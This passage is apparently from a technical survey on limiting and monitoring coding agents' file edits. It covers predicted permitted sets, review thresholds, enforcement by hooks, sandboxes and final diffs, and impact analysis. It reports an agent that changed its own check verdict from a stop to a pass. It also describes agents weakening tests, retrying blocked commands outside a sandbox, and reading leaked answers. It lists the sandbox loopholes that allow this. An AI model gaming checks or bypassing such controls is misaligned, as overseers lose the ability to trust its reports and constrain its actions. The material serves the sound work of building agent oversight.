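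The same study shows why a builder should compare the share of flags that are right with the base rate, the share of all actions that are out of scope. Each product has a permission checker, a language model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. Claude Code's checker blocked 30 actions, and 11 of the blocks (37 percent) were right. But 32 percent of all the actions it judged were out of scope, so random blocks would have been right almost as often. For the other two products, about a third of the blocks were right, but 42 percent of the actions were out of scope, so random blocks would have been right more often. In the 1,000-run example, random flags would be right 10 percent of the time, so the limit's 16 percent is only a modest improvement.

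Coverage varies a lot between predictors and projects. In *Scrouting* (2026), a small model's list contained every needed file for only 25 percent of 266 tasks from the same three projects. The share was 10 percent in Ansible and 38 percent in qutebrowser. A builder therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on their own project instead of borrowing one from another.

### Rules that admit more files

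Admission rules permit whole kinds of file that predictors tend to miss. Fattha and colleagues calculated the 52 percent false-alarm rate as if some of these rules were already in place, because they left tests, changelogs and build files out of the true set. The 57 Ansible fixes created 166 new files, about three each, and most were tests or changelog entries. Codex predicted the path of only 1 percent of such files. If every Ansible fix included at least one that Codex missed, Codex's list alone would cover at most the 22 issues it covered in the other two projects.

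Rules for documentation and new source files would help less. Codex missed documentation in at most 11 issues and missed 7 of the 10 new source files, so these rules could rescue at most 18 issues. The table shows the effect on the 1,000 runs, still assuming 90 catches.

| What the limit permits | Issues covered (of 105) | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's list alone | at most 22 | at least 711 | at most 11% |
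| Also tests, changelogs and build files | 50 | 471 | 16% |
| Also documentation and new source files | at most 68 | at least 317 | at most 22% |

The last row is optimistic, because each rule also lets some excess through. If the added rules lost ten of the 90 catches, the share of flags that are correct would fall to 20 percent. In the remaining 37 or more issues, the list is missing an existing source file, which only a better prediction or a search through dependences and history can supply.

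A narrow version of each rule keeps most of the benefit and lets less through.

| Kind of file | Narrow rule | Excess that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Existing tests that run the seed | A test that the agent weakened until it passed |
| Documentation | Pages that name the changed code or changed with it before | Needless rewriting of those pages |
| Changelogs | New entries only | An inaccurate entry |
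| New files | Named directories, such as tests/ | Leftover scripts and drafts in those directories |
| Build files | No general permission | None, but needed edits cause false alarms |

Build files are the exception because they list required packages and configure automatic checks. An agent with general permission to edit them could add an unsafe package or switch off a check.

Rules written for a specific type of task can be stricter still. Do and colleagues wrote separate policies for the task types in their benchmark. An agent asked to delete a file could delete only that file and could not create or modify any other. An agent asked to run or test code could not modify or delete anything. Such policies don't require predicting anything from the code, but they only suit tasks that clearly belong to one type.

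### Thresholds other than membership

A limit can tolerate edits to files outside the permitted set if they are within a certain number of dependence links of it. If the permitted set in the shop is money.py, its test and the document, a tolerance of one link also admits cart.py and invoice.py. This prevents a false alarm when the fix needs a neighbouring file, but it also allows a needless edit to cart.py, and stray edits may well be most common close to the task.

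Another option is to allow edits to a set number of files outside the prediction. Allowing one removes the false alarm from every task where the prediction missed a single file, but it also lets an agent rewrite auth.py, as long as it edits no other outside file.

Checking whether a file is permitted doesn't detect oversized edits within it, so the agent's patch also needs a threshold on changed lines. The replay provides a natural value, the size that 95 percent of past patches stay under. This threshold would flag 5 percent of the developers' own patches. Different kinds of tasks need separate thresholds, because one that suits new features will never catch a sixty-line repair of a one-line bug. Each extra test also adds false alarms. Two independent tests that each flag 5 percent of correct runs will together flag almost 10 percent.

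Changes to some paths should be flagged whatever the prediction. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a harness that compares what an agent declares about each command with the command's actual effects. It flags any change to a file that the operator has marked as protected, such as a test, but allows the change because the test itself may be wrong. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes without a human reviewer. For changes written by people, it excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting rules and any path on a blocklist. In the shop, auth.py would be an obvious choice for such a list.

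### Choosing a threshold from its costs

A stricter limit flags more runs for review, and a looser one misses more runs with excess edits. Let $r$ be the cost of reviewing a flag and $m$ the cost of missing a run with excess edits. Over 1,000 runs, the total cost is $561r + 10m$ with the strict limit in the example and $100m$ with no limit. The strict limit therefore has the lower total cost if $m$ is more than about six times $r$.

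That comparison leaves out intermediate thresholds. For example, a looser version that allows one outside file might flag 200 runs and catch 60 of the 100 with excess edits. These numbers are invented, but a replay and a silent trial would provide real ones.

| Limit | Runs flagged | Excess runs missed | Cheapest when a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | less than 3.3 reviews |
| Tolerates one outside file | 200 | 40 | 3.3 to 12 reviews |
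| Strict | 561 | 10 | more than 12 reviews |

The strict limit requires 361 more reviews than the looser one and catches only 30 more problems, or about 12 reviews per extra catch. If a review takes five minutes, each extra catch takes an hour, so the strict limit is worthwhile only when a miss would do more harm than losing that hour. Missing a leftover script would not, but missing a change to the login code probably would, which is why sensitive paths warrant a stricter limit.

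Teams often start from the number of reviews they can manage. Meta's Diff Risk Score ranks proposed changes by how likely they are to cause a failure in production. According to Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10 percent catches 60 percent of the changes that cause failures, so a flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged change. *DRS-OSS* (2025), which presents a similar open-source tool, reports that the riskiest 30 percent of commits contain 86 percent of the risky ones. Both tools predict faults rather than excess edits, so their accuracy figures don't apply to a limit on what an agent edits. A team can still use the same method to set one by ranking the runs, reviewing as many as it has time for, and measuring the catch rate at that point.

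The choice of limit also depends on what happens to a flagged change. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Prime Video, argues that extra false alarms are acceptable when a flag leads to a review instead of an automatic block. But timely reviews are becoming scarcer. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

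The threshold can vary with the source of a change. By default, only the safest 5 percent of people's changes are eligible for RADAR's automatic review. The figure rises to 20 percent for most automated sources and 50 percent for approved instruction sets with a strong safety record. A limit on edits could likewise start strict for a new kind of task and loosen as correct runs accumulate.

### Faults of the reference patch

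Errors in the reference patches cause errors in the measured rates, and one source is commits that mix changes made for different purposes. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) reports how volunteer researchers labelled 289,904 changed lines from 3,498 bug-fixing commits in 28 Java projects. Four people judged each line, and a label counted if at least three agreed. They found that 25 percent of the lines fixed the bug, 40 percent changed tests and 14 percent changed documentation.

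Most of those other lines do no harm here, because a correct solution often needs tests and documentation too. They do harm when none of the changed lines in a production file contributes to the fix. If the permitted set correctly leaves that file out, the replay still records a false alarm. Herbold and colleagues estimate that this affects between 7 and 21 percent of production file changes, and between 9 and 23 percent of bugs. The ranges are wide because the labellers did not agree on 14 percent of the production lines, mostly over whether a line was part of the fix.

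Mixed commits are unlikely to explain most of the false alarms in the example. Even if the highest estimate held for Fattha and colleagues' issues, mistakes in the reference patches would account for at most 24 of the 55 failures. The other 31 would still give a false-alarm rate of 30 percent.

Patches can also be incomplete. The 3,498 commits fixed 2,328 bugs, about 1.5 commits per bug, so a replay that takes one commit per task will often miss part of the fix. Suppose the shop's developers corrected money.py and its test, then updated docs/prices.md a week later when a customer complained. If the replay used only the first commit, a limit that left out the document would get a perfect score. To avoid this, the builder should join all commits that cite the same issue and look for follow-up corrections over the next few weeks.

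A builder can also replay agents' solutions that pass the tests, to allow for other correct fixes. These solutions may contain unneeded edits, so a person has to mark the needed files first.

Later history may be used to complete the needed set, but the predictor must not have access to it. Sun and colleagues exclude everything newer than the snapshot, including the descriptions and review comments of the changes under test. A co-change miner must also use only history up to the snapshot. Leaks can be hard to notice. Fattha and colleagues audited their logs and found that agents in 44 runs had searched a temporary directory shared by several programs. In 4 of those runs, the agents came across the researchers' own files containing the answers. The researchers fixed the leak and repeated the affected runs.

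The model's training data may contain the fix too, so the safest changes to replay are those merged after the training data ends. All 19 Ansible issues from 2026 were newer than the training data of Claude Haiku 4.5. The exploring agent had an F1 of 0.78 on them, higher than on the older Ansible issues, so there is no sign that it depended on remembered fixes. However, the newer issues required fewer files, which makes them easier.

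### Silent runs on live agents

In a silent trial, the harness records every file that the limit would have flagged, without blocking the edit or telling the agent. This captures things that a replay cannot, such as alternative fixes, leftover files and caches.

People then label a sample of the runs, and they should label each file rather than each run as a whole. A limit that wrongly excludes a needed file on half the tasks will flag about half the runs that contain excess edits, even if it never detects an excess edit. Labeling whole runs would count those flags as correct detections.

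The sample has to include unflagged runs, because those contain the misses. In the example, only 10 of the 439 unflagged runs have excess edits, so a sample of 100 would contain about two, too few to estimate the catch rate reliably. A builder can supplement the sample by adding stray edits to correct runs and checking whether the limit flags them. These added edits are probably easier to catch than real ones, so the catch rate they give is best treated as an upper bound.

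Labellers also need written rules about what counts as excess. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that were in neither the request nor the information the agent had retrieved. Without written rules, a labeller who knows the project well may mark an edit as excess even though nothing in the task ruled it out.

No published study seems to have tested live coding agents under a limit computed by impact analysis. Do and colleagues enforced their hand-written policies on agents, but they did not report how often the agents created, updated or deleted files under them, because the policies restrict those actions.

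*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes the closest live test. The researchers used Claude Code for nine pieces of work in seven projects, including programs, books and the paper itself. A model wrote a detailed plan that listed the files for each task, and the researchers approved it. One agent carried out each task under instructions to change only those files. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent compared the folder with the plan.

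The coordinator flagged 11 of 247 checks. Six flags came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud, and three from edits that the coordinator made at the researchers' request or with their permission. One came from a test command that rebuilt files missing from the plan. The last came from the agent doing the tasks, which had run a syntax check that left cache files behind. So the agent rarely changed files outside its list, but the study had no comparison without the list, and Abdo and Brom do not credit the limit with this result.

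The flag rate of 4 percent is much lower than the 52 percent from the replay, probably because the lists came from detailed plans for narrow tasks. It is also an undercount, because the researchers reread the log and found more undeclared changes in checks that the coordinator had passed. In one case, the coordinator recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script failed only because it edited the wrong row. A silent trial should keep its log where the agent cannot edit it, as the harness in *EPISTEME* does by storing its records outside the agent's workspace.

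## Enforcing the limit and widening it during a run

Once the builder knows from a silent trial how often the limit is right, the harness can start to act on its flags. The builder has to choose where to check the agent's edits and how to handle those outside the permitted set. The estimate can miss a necessary file on half of all tasks, so the agent also needs a way to get permission to edit such files.

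### Where the limit can act

A harness can state the limit in the prompt, check each write before it happens, set file permissions in a sandbox, or compare the finished change with the permitted set. (A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system restricts what a program can read and write.)

| Where the limit acts | What it detects | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | A few tokens | The agent ignores the limit, or obeys a wrong one |
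| Editing tool | Each write through that tool, before it happens | One lookup per write | Shell commands, formatters and code generators bypass it |
| Sandbox | Each write by a process inside the sandbox | Setup on every platform | Some tools run outside it, and others stop working inside it |
| Final diff | Every change left in the repository | One comparison per run | It comes late and includes the user's own edits |

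Stating the scope in the prompt makes the agent somewhat less likely to exceed it, but doesn't enforce it. According to *Configure permissions* in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, a prompt can influence what the model attempts, but only the harness applies the access rules.

In Claude Code, a builder can check each write with a hook, a program that the harness runs before a tool call. The hook can block the call, make the harness ask the user, or pass the call on to the ordinary rules. A hook suits an estimated limit because it can look up the permitted set for the current task. It can also stop a stray edit before other edits depend on that edit.

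A check on the editing tool alone misses whatever the agent changes through the shell, for example by running a formatter. Claude Code also applies its edit rules to shell commands it recognises, such as sed, but not to a Python script that opens files itself. Copilot's command-line version splits a shell command into pieces and checks those that look like paths. GitHub warns that this check can miss paths inside complex commands and does not expand most variables. Some commands, such as "npm run build", don't name the files they will write, so reading the command can't reveal them.

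The harness can close most of this gap by listing the changed files after every shell command. This can't prevent a write, but it lets the harness respond immediately, while the command that was running can still be identified. It requires one scan of the repository per command.

A sandbox can block such writes in advance. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start, including formatters. The built-in editing tools run outside it, so a builder also needs a hook or permission rules to limit them. By default, sandboxed commands can write anywhere in the working directory, so a builder has to list the paths to block within the repository. If the harness changes that list during a session, the new list applies to the next command, so the limit can be widened during a run.

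Claude Code's sandbox has two loopholes that a builder should close in the settings. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox cannot start. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, and a rule that already allows the command also allows the retry. Codex is stricter in the first case and, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, does not run a command if the platform cannot enforce the chosen policy.

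File permissions can also break ordinary tools. Test runners write caches, and many programs save a file by writing a new copy beside it and renaming the copy, which requires permission to write to the directory. When these writes are blocked, the agent gets only an "operation not permitted" error, which it may mistake for a fault in the project. A sandbox is therefore better at protecting a few fixed paths than at enforcing an estimate that changes with every task.

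### Whose edits the final diff contains

The final diff includes edits made with any tool, but it doesn't show changes to files outside the repository or who made each change. It is also available only at the end of the run, when the agent may have already built a whole solution on an edit that the limit would have flagged.

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0 percent of the sessions in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of real coding sessions with agents. Many of those changes may fall inside the permitted set, so 59.0 percent is not the rate at which a check would mistake a user's edit for a violation by the agent. But user edits are common enough that a harness should never undo an edit outside that set without knowing that the agent made it.

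To tell the agent's edits from other changes, the harness can record a hash of every file before and after each tool call. If a file changes between calls, the user or another program changed it. Synchronising software, for example, caused six of the flags in Abdo and Brom's trial. If a file changes while a command is running, the source of the change remains unclear. A separate worktree, a second working copy of the same repository, avoids most of the problem. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends one to keep concurrent changes apart.

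A user's edit can also change what the agent needs to edit. Tan and colleagues inserted small, plausible but wrong edits into the code agents were working on and told the agents the user had made them. Across nine models, the average share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points, and 63.3 percent of the failed runs still contained the wrong code. If a user makes such a mistake in a file outside the limit, the agent has no permission to correct it. The permitted set should therefore expand to include any file the user edits during a run, unless that file is on a protected list.

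### Path rules in existing products

Explyt, a coding assistant, has a setting that closely resembles a file limit. According to Explyt's *Edit Scope*, the user attaches files or folders to the chat and marks the ones the agent may change. The agent can still read other files, but it can write only to the marked files and existing files in the marked folders. The user can remove entries or clear the list. Explyt also advises checking the list of changed files at the end.

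Explyt's setting involves no estimate because the user chooses which files the agent may edit. A predictor could propose the list for the user to correct. For the shop's rounding task, the user would mark money.py, the test and the document, and the agent could finish. But the agent cannot create files anywhere, even in a marked folder. The fixes for the 105 issues that Fattha and colleagues studied created 185 new files, so this rule would block part of many ordinary tasks.

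The larger products usually let the agent edit the whole project but protect a few paths. GitHub (2025) added a setting to Copilot in VS Code that makes it ask before editing files that match chosen patterns. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a similar default list, which includes the .git directory, editor settings, package.json and .env. The agent can edit most other files without asking. Codex's standard workspace profile keeps .git and .codex read-only.

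A builder who instead wants to close a project except for a few files has to know how each product resolves conflicting rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a rule that denies all edits would override one that allows edits to money.py. The solution is to write allow rules for the permitted files and use dontAsk mode, which refuses any call that needs approval and does not have it in advance. In Codex, the rule for the more specific path takes precedence, so a profile can give read access to the repository and write access to a few paths in it.

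An organisation also has to decide who can change the rules. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, users cannot override a deny rule set by an administrator. They can widen the sandbox's access, however, because its path lists merge across settings files. Protected paths therefore belong in the administrator's deny rules.

### What to do about a flag

The mildest response to an edit outside the limit is to record it and let the run continue. The agent loses no time, and a reviewer can check the recorded edits before the merge. This is enough for a leftover test script, but not for an edit that could do harm before anyone reads the record.

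Another option is to ask the agent why it needs the file. This takes only a few tokens and may make the agent reconsider. A language model can also produce a plausible reason for an unneeded edit, so the answer alone shouldn't be enough for permission. The answer should also go into a record that a program reads. In an early run of the Spec Growth Engine, a tool for developing software with agents, the agent broke a rule and described what it had done in prose that no automated check read.

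Asking a person is more reliable, as long as the person has time to look. The run either waits for an answer or continues and risks having to undo work. Some products use a model instead of a person. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a VS Code setting in which a model evaluates each tool call and passes any it does not approve to the user. OpenAI says it uses automatic review in its own Codex setup. However, in tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, only about a third of the blocks by such checkers were correct on deliberately vague tasks.

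The harness can also refuse edits outside the estimated limit. If half of all tasks need a file that the estimate missed, refusal prevents a correct solution to those tasks, however capable the agent is. Flagging such an edit instead requires one review. The harness should therefore flag edits outside an estimated limit and leave a way to proceed.

Refusing edits outright suits a short list of protected paths, such as auth.py, the settings for automatic checks, and the limit's own configuration. One bad edit to these files can do lasting damage. A team writes the list by hand and few tasks need those files, so mistaken refusals are rare, and a person can fix one by allowing edits to the path before the agent tries again. The list also stays the same from task to task, so the sandbox can enforce it against shell commands.

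### A procedure for widening the limit

When the agent needs a file outside the permitted set, the set should grow before the edit. The harness can handle this in five steps:

1. It holds the write and asks the agent to name the file, the intended edit, the reason, and the dependence that leads to the file.
2. It checks that the path is not protected and that the dependence existed before the run began.
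3. It checks the reason against evidence, such as a failing test or a sentence that the change makes false.
4. If the evidence holds, it adds that one file for this run only, records the request and lets the edit proceed. Otherwise, it asks a person.
5. At the end, it compares the final diff with the enlarged set and gives the reviewer the list of additions.

Suppose the shop's permitted set contains only money.py and its test. The agent asks to add docs/prices.md because the page describes the old rounding rule. The change history links the page to money.py, although no import does. The harness can add the file because the old rule in its text is evidence for the request.

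If the agent asks for cart.py, the dependence check passes because cart.py imports money.py. But cart.py needs no edit, so the agent has no failing test to show. In a case like this, step 3 is the main safeguard against an unnecessary edit. A program can confirm that a test fails, but a person or a second model has to judge whether a sentence is out of date.

The dependence should start from the original permitted set and run in one direction. Otherwise, a series of small additions could open the whole codebase to edits, just as a search that changes direction at every step does. Capping the number of additions per run adds some protection, since a run that needs many probably started from a bad estimate.

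### Declared expansion in AuditCoder

Huang, Zhou and Lyu (2026), in *AuditCoder*, describe a system with a strict rule for widening. AuditCoder plans a program as a set of parts and records which part owns each piece of code. When a check fails, it uses the error and its records to choose the parts it may rewrite. It then extends this scope as follows:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t \cup J_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the scope after $t$ extensions, and $J_t$ contains the parts that the next request adds. Each request must list those parts, the intended changes and the findings that support them. The extensions continue until the scope contains every intended edit. If a request has no supporting finding, or the scope would include the whole program, AuditCoder abandons the repair.

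AuditCoder does not let the scope grow once rewriting begins. If a new version changes code outside the scope, AuditCoder rejects it without running it. It runs every other version through all the checks, keeps it only if the results improve, and otherwise restores the old program.

Huang and colleagues ran AuditCoder on 200 programming exercises, and 52 of the first attempts failed. AuditCoder found a scope for repairing 44 of them. Thirty of the repairs passed the hidden tests, and AuditCoder rolled back the other 14. The final scopes averaged 22 percent of the program's parts, but the 30 successful repairs changed about 56 percent of the lines. A scope with few parts can still permit a large rewrite, as a file limit can.

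In a separate test, Huang and colleagues put one fault into each of 100 working programs. AuditCoder chose a scope for 93 of them, and 88 of these scopes contained the fault. It repaired 85 programs, while two rival systems that declare no scope repaired 86 and 87. Declaring the scope therefore prevented few repairs, if any. However, they tested only single programs, not repositories with dependences between files. The results also combine repairs that needed an extension with repairs that did not, so they are weak evidence about widening.

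### Three levels of approval

A large system needs different levels of approval, because adding a small helper file is less risky than adding a module that everything uses. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a design that bases approval on how far a change reaches and how easy it is to reverse. Each part of the program has a specification, which includes a contract stating what other parts can rely on it to do.

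| Level | Typical change | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| AUTO | Internal code of one part | None |
| SOFT | A new component, or an addition to a contract | The agent proceeds and a person reviews later |
| HARD | A broken contract, or a change to a rule for the whole system | A person approves before the merge |

The engine also checks the code against the specifications and blocks a merge if a file belongs to no part, or if one part imports another without declaring the dependency. An agent can therefore write code that uses a new dependency before declaring it, but must declare it before the code can merge.

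In *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, October 2026), a HARD change no longer stops an unattended run. The change stays pending, and the affected parts cannot count as verified until a person accepts it. If the person rejects it, the engine blocks the work and sends the agent the reason. The agent can also request a temporary exemption from some rules, but only a person can grant one, with a named owner and an expiry date.

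Grabowski argues that asking afterwards is usually better, because a person can foresee the most consequential decisions and settle them before the run. This is reasonable for code under version control, where edits are easy to undo, but it would not protect the shop from an agent that deletes the only copy of a password file.

The published trials are small. In one, an agent built a number-guessing game in 15 minutes and left one request waiting for a person. Three other runs left two, six and nine items. The engine can also be too strict. When a model shortened a specification from 55 lines to 50 without changing its substance, the engine classed the change as HARD because it could not distinguish a rewording from a broken promise. Grabowski does not measure how often the three levels stop a harmful change.

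When the limit is a set of permitted files, the approval level can be AUTO for edits inside the set, SOFT for adding a file with checked evidence, and HARD for a central module. A file's reach, meaning how much other code a change to it could affect, should determine the approval level but not whether the file needs an edit, since it is a poor guide to that.

### Side effects to watch

An agent that cannot edit a shared file may copy its code instead. If the limit permits edits to invoice.py but not money.py, the agent can write a second rounding function inside invoice.py. The invoice test would pass, but cart.py would still round the old way, and the shop would have two rounding rules to maintain. Grabowski's design includes a register of what each part can do, so that an agent can look for an existing function before writing one. The register is a precaution against duplication in general,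 and it is still conjecture that edit limits cause more of it. A builder could test this by running the same tasks with and without the limit and searching the patches for code that already exists elsewhere in the repository.

Limits may also cause incomplete fixes, such as a rounding fix that leaves the document out of date. The closest measurement is from AuditCoder, where 5 of the 93 scopes left out the faulty part. A failed check exposes that kind of error, but no test would expose the outdated document. No one has measured how often a limit on a repository makes an agent leave a fix incomplete, so the harness should ask the agent at the end to list any edits it would have made without the limit.

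Reviewers may start to approve requests out of habit. In the example of 1,000 runs, about five of every six flags were false alarms, so a reviewer who always approved would usually be right. With that many false alarms, reviewers would probably stop checking, but for edit limits this is also conjecture.

In current products, a careless approval can permit more than the change requested. In VS Code, according to Microsoft, a user can approve an edit for one file or for a folder, and the folder option covers the whole Git repository around the file. In Copilot's command-line version, a user who approves deleting one file for the rest of the session also approves every later use of the delete command in that session. An approval under an estimated limit should cover one file and expire when the run ends. To measure careless approval, a team can occasionally insert a plainly unneeded request,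 such as one to edit auth.py during the rounding task, and count how often reviewers approve it.

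## Checking what a permitted edit can break

A coding agent can make only permitted edits and still break code elsewhere, because everything that uses an edited function depends on how the function behaves. *FC-SWE* (2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. Django crashed when a setting made it skip a loop, because only the loop set a flag that later code read. One patch moved the line that set the flag from inside the loop to before it. The task's test then passed, but 30 other tests failed, because the loop also needed to reset the flag on every pass. Another patch set the flag before the loop, kept the line inside it, and broke nothing. A limit on which files the agent can edit would not distinguish between the two patches.

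An edit can also change how other code has to call a function. Do and colleagues asked an agent using GPT-5 to complete a small function, fib(cv=1, lv=0), which adds its two inputs. The agent also changed both default values to None and made the function return 1 whenever cv was missing. A caller that passes only lv=5 gets 6 from the project's own version but 1 from the agent's.

Agents often break working code. *TensorBench* (2026), which tests agents on a framework for numerical computing, reports that the share of patches that broke at least one existing test ranged from 16.1 percent for Claude 4.7 to 36.7 percent for Codex 5.4. Codex 5.4 solved more tasks than Codex 5.3 but also broke tests more often, so a higher success rate does not guarantee safer edits.

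Newer models have the same problem over longer stretches of work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models chains of 20 requests, each request building on the code the previous one left. Depending on the model, 23 to 43 percent of the chains had at least one request where the model broke a passing test. For all but one of the models, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour that the request had not touched. The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, and only 14 to 33 percent of the tests that failed passed again later in the chain.

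Impact analysis is much better suited to checking what an edit can break than to limiting edits. It starts from the actual edit, so nobody has to guess a seed, and it estimates which behaviour that edit affects. An overestimate only leads to some extra testing.

### From a failed test to the responsible change

Chianti (Ren, Shah and colleagues, 2003) is a tool that compares two versions of a Java program. It first splits the difference into atomic changes, such as adding an empty method, changing a method's body or deleting a field. It then finds the tests that these changes may affect and, for each of those tests, the changes that may have affected it.

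Suppose an agent fixes the shop's rounding and also rewrites the currency formatting in money.py, which the limit permits. It changes the body of to_cents, adds a function called add_symbol, and makes the existing function format_amount call it. The shop has three tests. One checks that a cart rounds 0.125 up, one checks the text of a printed invoice, and one checks a login.

Chianti's method selects a test if, before the edit, the test called a method that the edit changed or deleted:

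$$T_{\text{affected}} = \{\, t : N(t) \cap (C \cup D) \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

Here $N(t)$ is the set of methods that test $t$ calls, directly or through others, $C$ is the set of changed methods and $D$ the set of deleted ones. This selects the cart and invoice tests and leaves out the login test. To find the changes that may explain each result, the method uses the calls made after the edit:

$$A(t) = \{\, a' : a' \preceq a \text{ for some } a \in N'(t) \cap (C \cup M) \,\}$$

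$N'(t)$ is the set of methods that the test calls in the new version, $M$ is the set of new methods, and $a' \preceq a$ means that $a'$ is either the change $a$ itself or one that $a$ requires. For example, filling in the body of add_symbol requires first adding the function.

Suppose that after the edit, the cart test starts passing and the invoice test starts failing. *Finding Failure-Inducing Changes in Java Programs using Change Classification* (Stoerzer, Ryder and colleagues, 2006) uses such results to colour the changes. A change is red if it affects only tests that got worse, green if it affects only tests that improved, and yellow if it affects both.

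| Atomic change in money.py | Affects the cart test (now passes) | Affects the invoice test (now fails) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New body for to_cents | Yes | Yes | Yellow |
| New function add_symbol | No | Yes | Red |
| Body of add_symbol | No | Yes | Red |
| New body for format_amount | No | Yes | Red |

The red changes are the formatting edits that nobody requested. In this case, checking for broken tests also reveals excess edits that a limit on files would miss.

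Both formulas leave out calls that reach a different method without any edit to the calling code. If the agent gives one kind of item its own price method, an existing call to item.price() in another file may start to run the new method. Chianti records this change in which method runs as a separate kind of atomic change and includes it in both steps. Java also allows overloading, where methods share a name and the types of their inputs determine which one is called. Adding an overloaded method can change what an unedited caller does, so Chianti marks the caller as changed.

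Ren and colleagues ran Chianti on 20 mostly weekly sets of changes to Daikon, a Java program that had 40 to 62 unit tests at the time. On average, the changes affected 62.4 percent of the tests, so running only the affected tests would have skipped only about a third of them. An agent's patch for one task should usually affect fewer tests, because some of these weeks contained thousands of atomic changes. Chianti was more selective when tracing affected tests back to the changes that affected them. On average, only 5.9 percent of the changes affected each of those tests.

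Stoerzer and colleagues later applied the colours to two Daikon versions that differed by 6,093 atomic changes, after which two tests had started to fail. Chianti's analysis cut the possible causes to 35 changes for the first test and 34 for the second. The best colouring rule marked four of these red for the first test and three for the second, including the real causes. In a second experiment, on students' programs, a different rule did best. It focused attention correctly for 47.5 percent of 444 tests that had got worse, and misled in one case. Because no rule was best in both experiments, a harness should treat the colours as hints about where to look.

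Such hints could help an agent. When Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 once which tests had failed, the models repaired about as many mistakes as they did after three rounds of being told only that their work was wrong. Naming the likely cause might help further, though neither team tested this on agents.

### TDAD's list of tests

Chianti analyses a finished edit, but an agent can also use a list of related tests while it works. The tool in *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) makes such a list for Python repositories, using a graph whose nodes are files, functions, classes and tests. Five kinds of edge record which file contains a function or class, which function calls another, which file imports another, which class inherits from another, and which test checks a piece of code. TDAD mostly infers the test links from names. For example, it links test_money.py to money.py.

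TDAD looks for tests connected to a changed file in four ways and scores each connection:

$$\text{score} = 0.7\,w + 0.3\,c$$

The weight $w$ depends on the type of connection, and the confidence $c$ depends on how reliable the connection is. If several connections lead to the same test, TDAD keeps the highest score. The last column below shows the formula's result for the default settings.

| Connection between test and changed code | $w$ | $c$ | Score |
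|---|---|---|---|
| The test checks the code directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| The test's file depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| One to three calls lead from the test to the code | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| The test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

TDAD counts scores of at least 0.8 as high and those below 0.5 as low, and selects at most 50 tests. Alonso and colleagues chose these numbers by judgement and refined them by trial. The agent receives a text file that maps source files to test files, along with 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

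Alonso and colleagues tried TDAD on the first 100 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that runs on a home computer. They compared it with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that told the agent to write tests first but did not list any.

| | Ordinary prompt | Write tests first | TDAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
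| Previously passing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30.2%) | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.8%) |

The paper's headline result is a 70 percent reduction in broken tests, from 6.08 to 1.82 percent. But the share of patches that broke something rose slightly with TDAD, from 30.2 percent to 33.8 percent (25 of 74), which the paper prints as 33.3 percent.

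A few tasks account for the difference between these two measures. With the ordinary prompt, one patch to astropy, an astronomy library, broke all 322 tests in its task, and another broke all 80 in its task, for 402 of the 562 failures. With TDAD, the agent broke 12 tests in the larger task and produced no patch for the smaller one. Without these two tasks, the failure rates are 160 of 8,843 tests (1.81 percent) with the ordinary prompt and 143 of 8,214 (1.74 percent) with TDAD, so the reduction almost disappears.

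The finding that instructions to write tests first cause harm is just as fragile. Four patches that broke every test in their tasks caused 683 of the 799 failures. Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with severe failures. Without those five, the failure rates are 1.84 percent for the ordinary prompt, 1.59 percent for writing tests first and 1.74 percent for TDAD.

Alonso and colleagues prefer to count broken tests because a patch that breaks 322 is much worse than a patch that breaks one. That is reasonable, and leaving out the worst patches would hide the benefit of a tool that prevented them. But the number of patches that broke every test fell only from three to one, which could easily be chance. Such a patch may have stopped the code from loading, in which case running almost any test would expose it.

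They also suggest that the agent produced fewer patches because of the list's warnings about risky changes. Instructions to write tests first reduced the number of patches almost as much without any list, so the list is probably not the reason. In a second trial, on 25 tasks with another small model, TDAD raised the number of tasks solved from six to eight. No tests broke with or without TDAD, so this trial gives no evidence about whether it prevents damage.

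### Letting the harness run the tests

TDAD relies on the agent to look up and run the tests, whereas in *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) the harness does this. That paper's agent speeds up existing code without changing its results. Each time the agent submits a patch, the harness uses coverage data to select the tests the patch affects, runs them and returns any failures. This selection cut the number of tests by 66 to 99 percent on one benchmark and by 47 to 98 percent on another.

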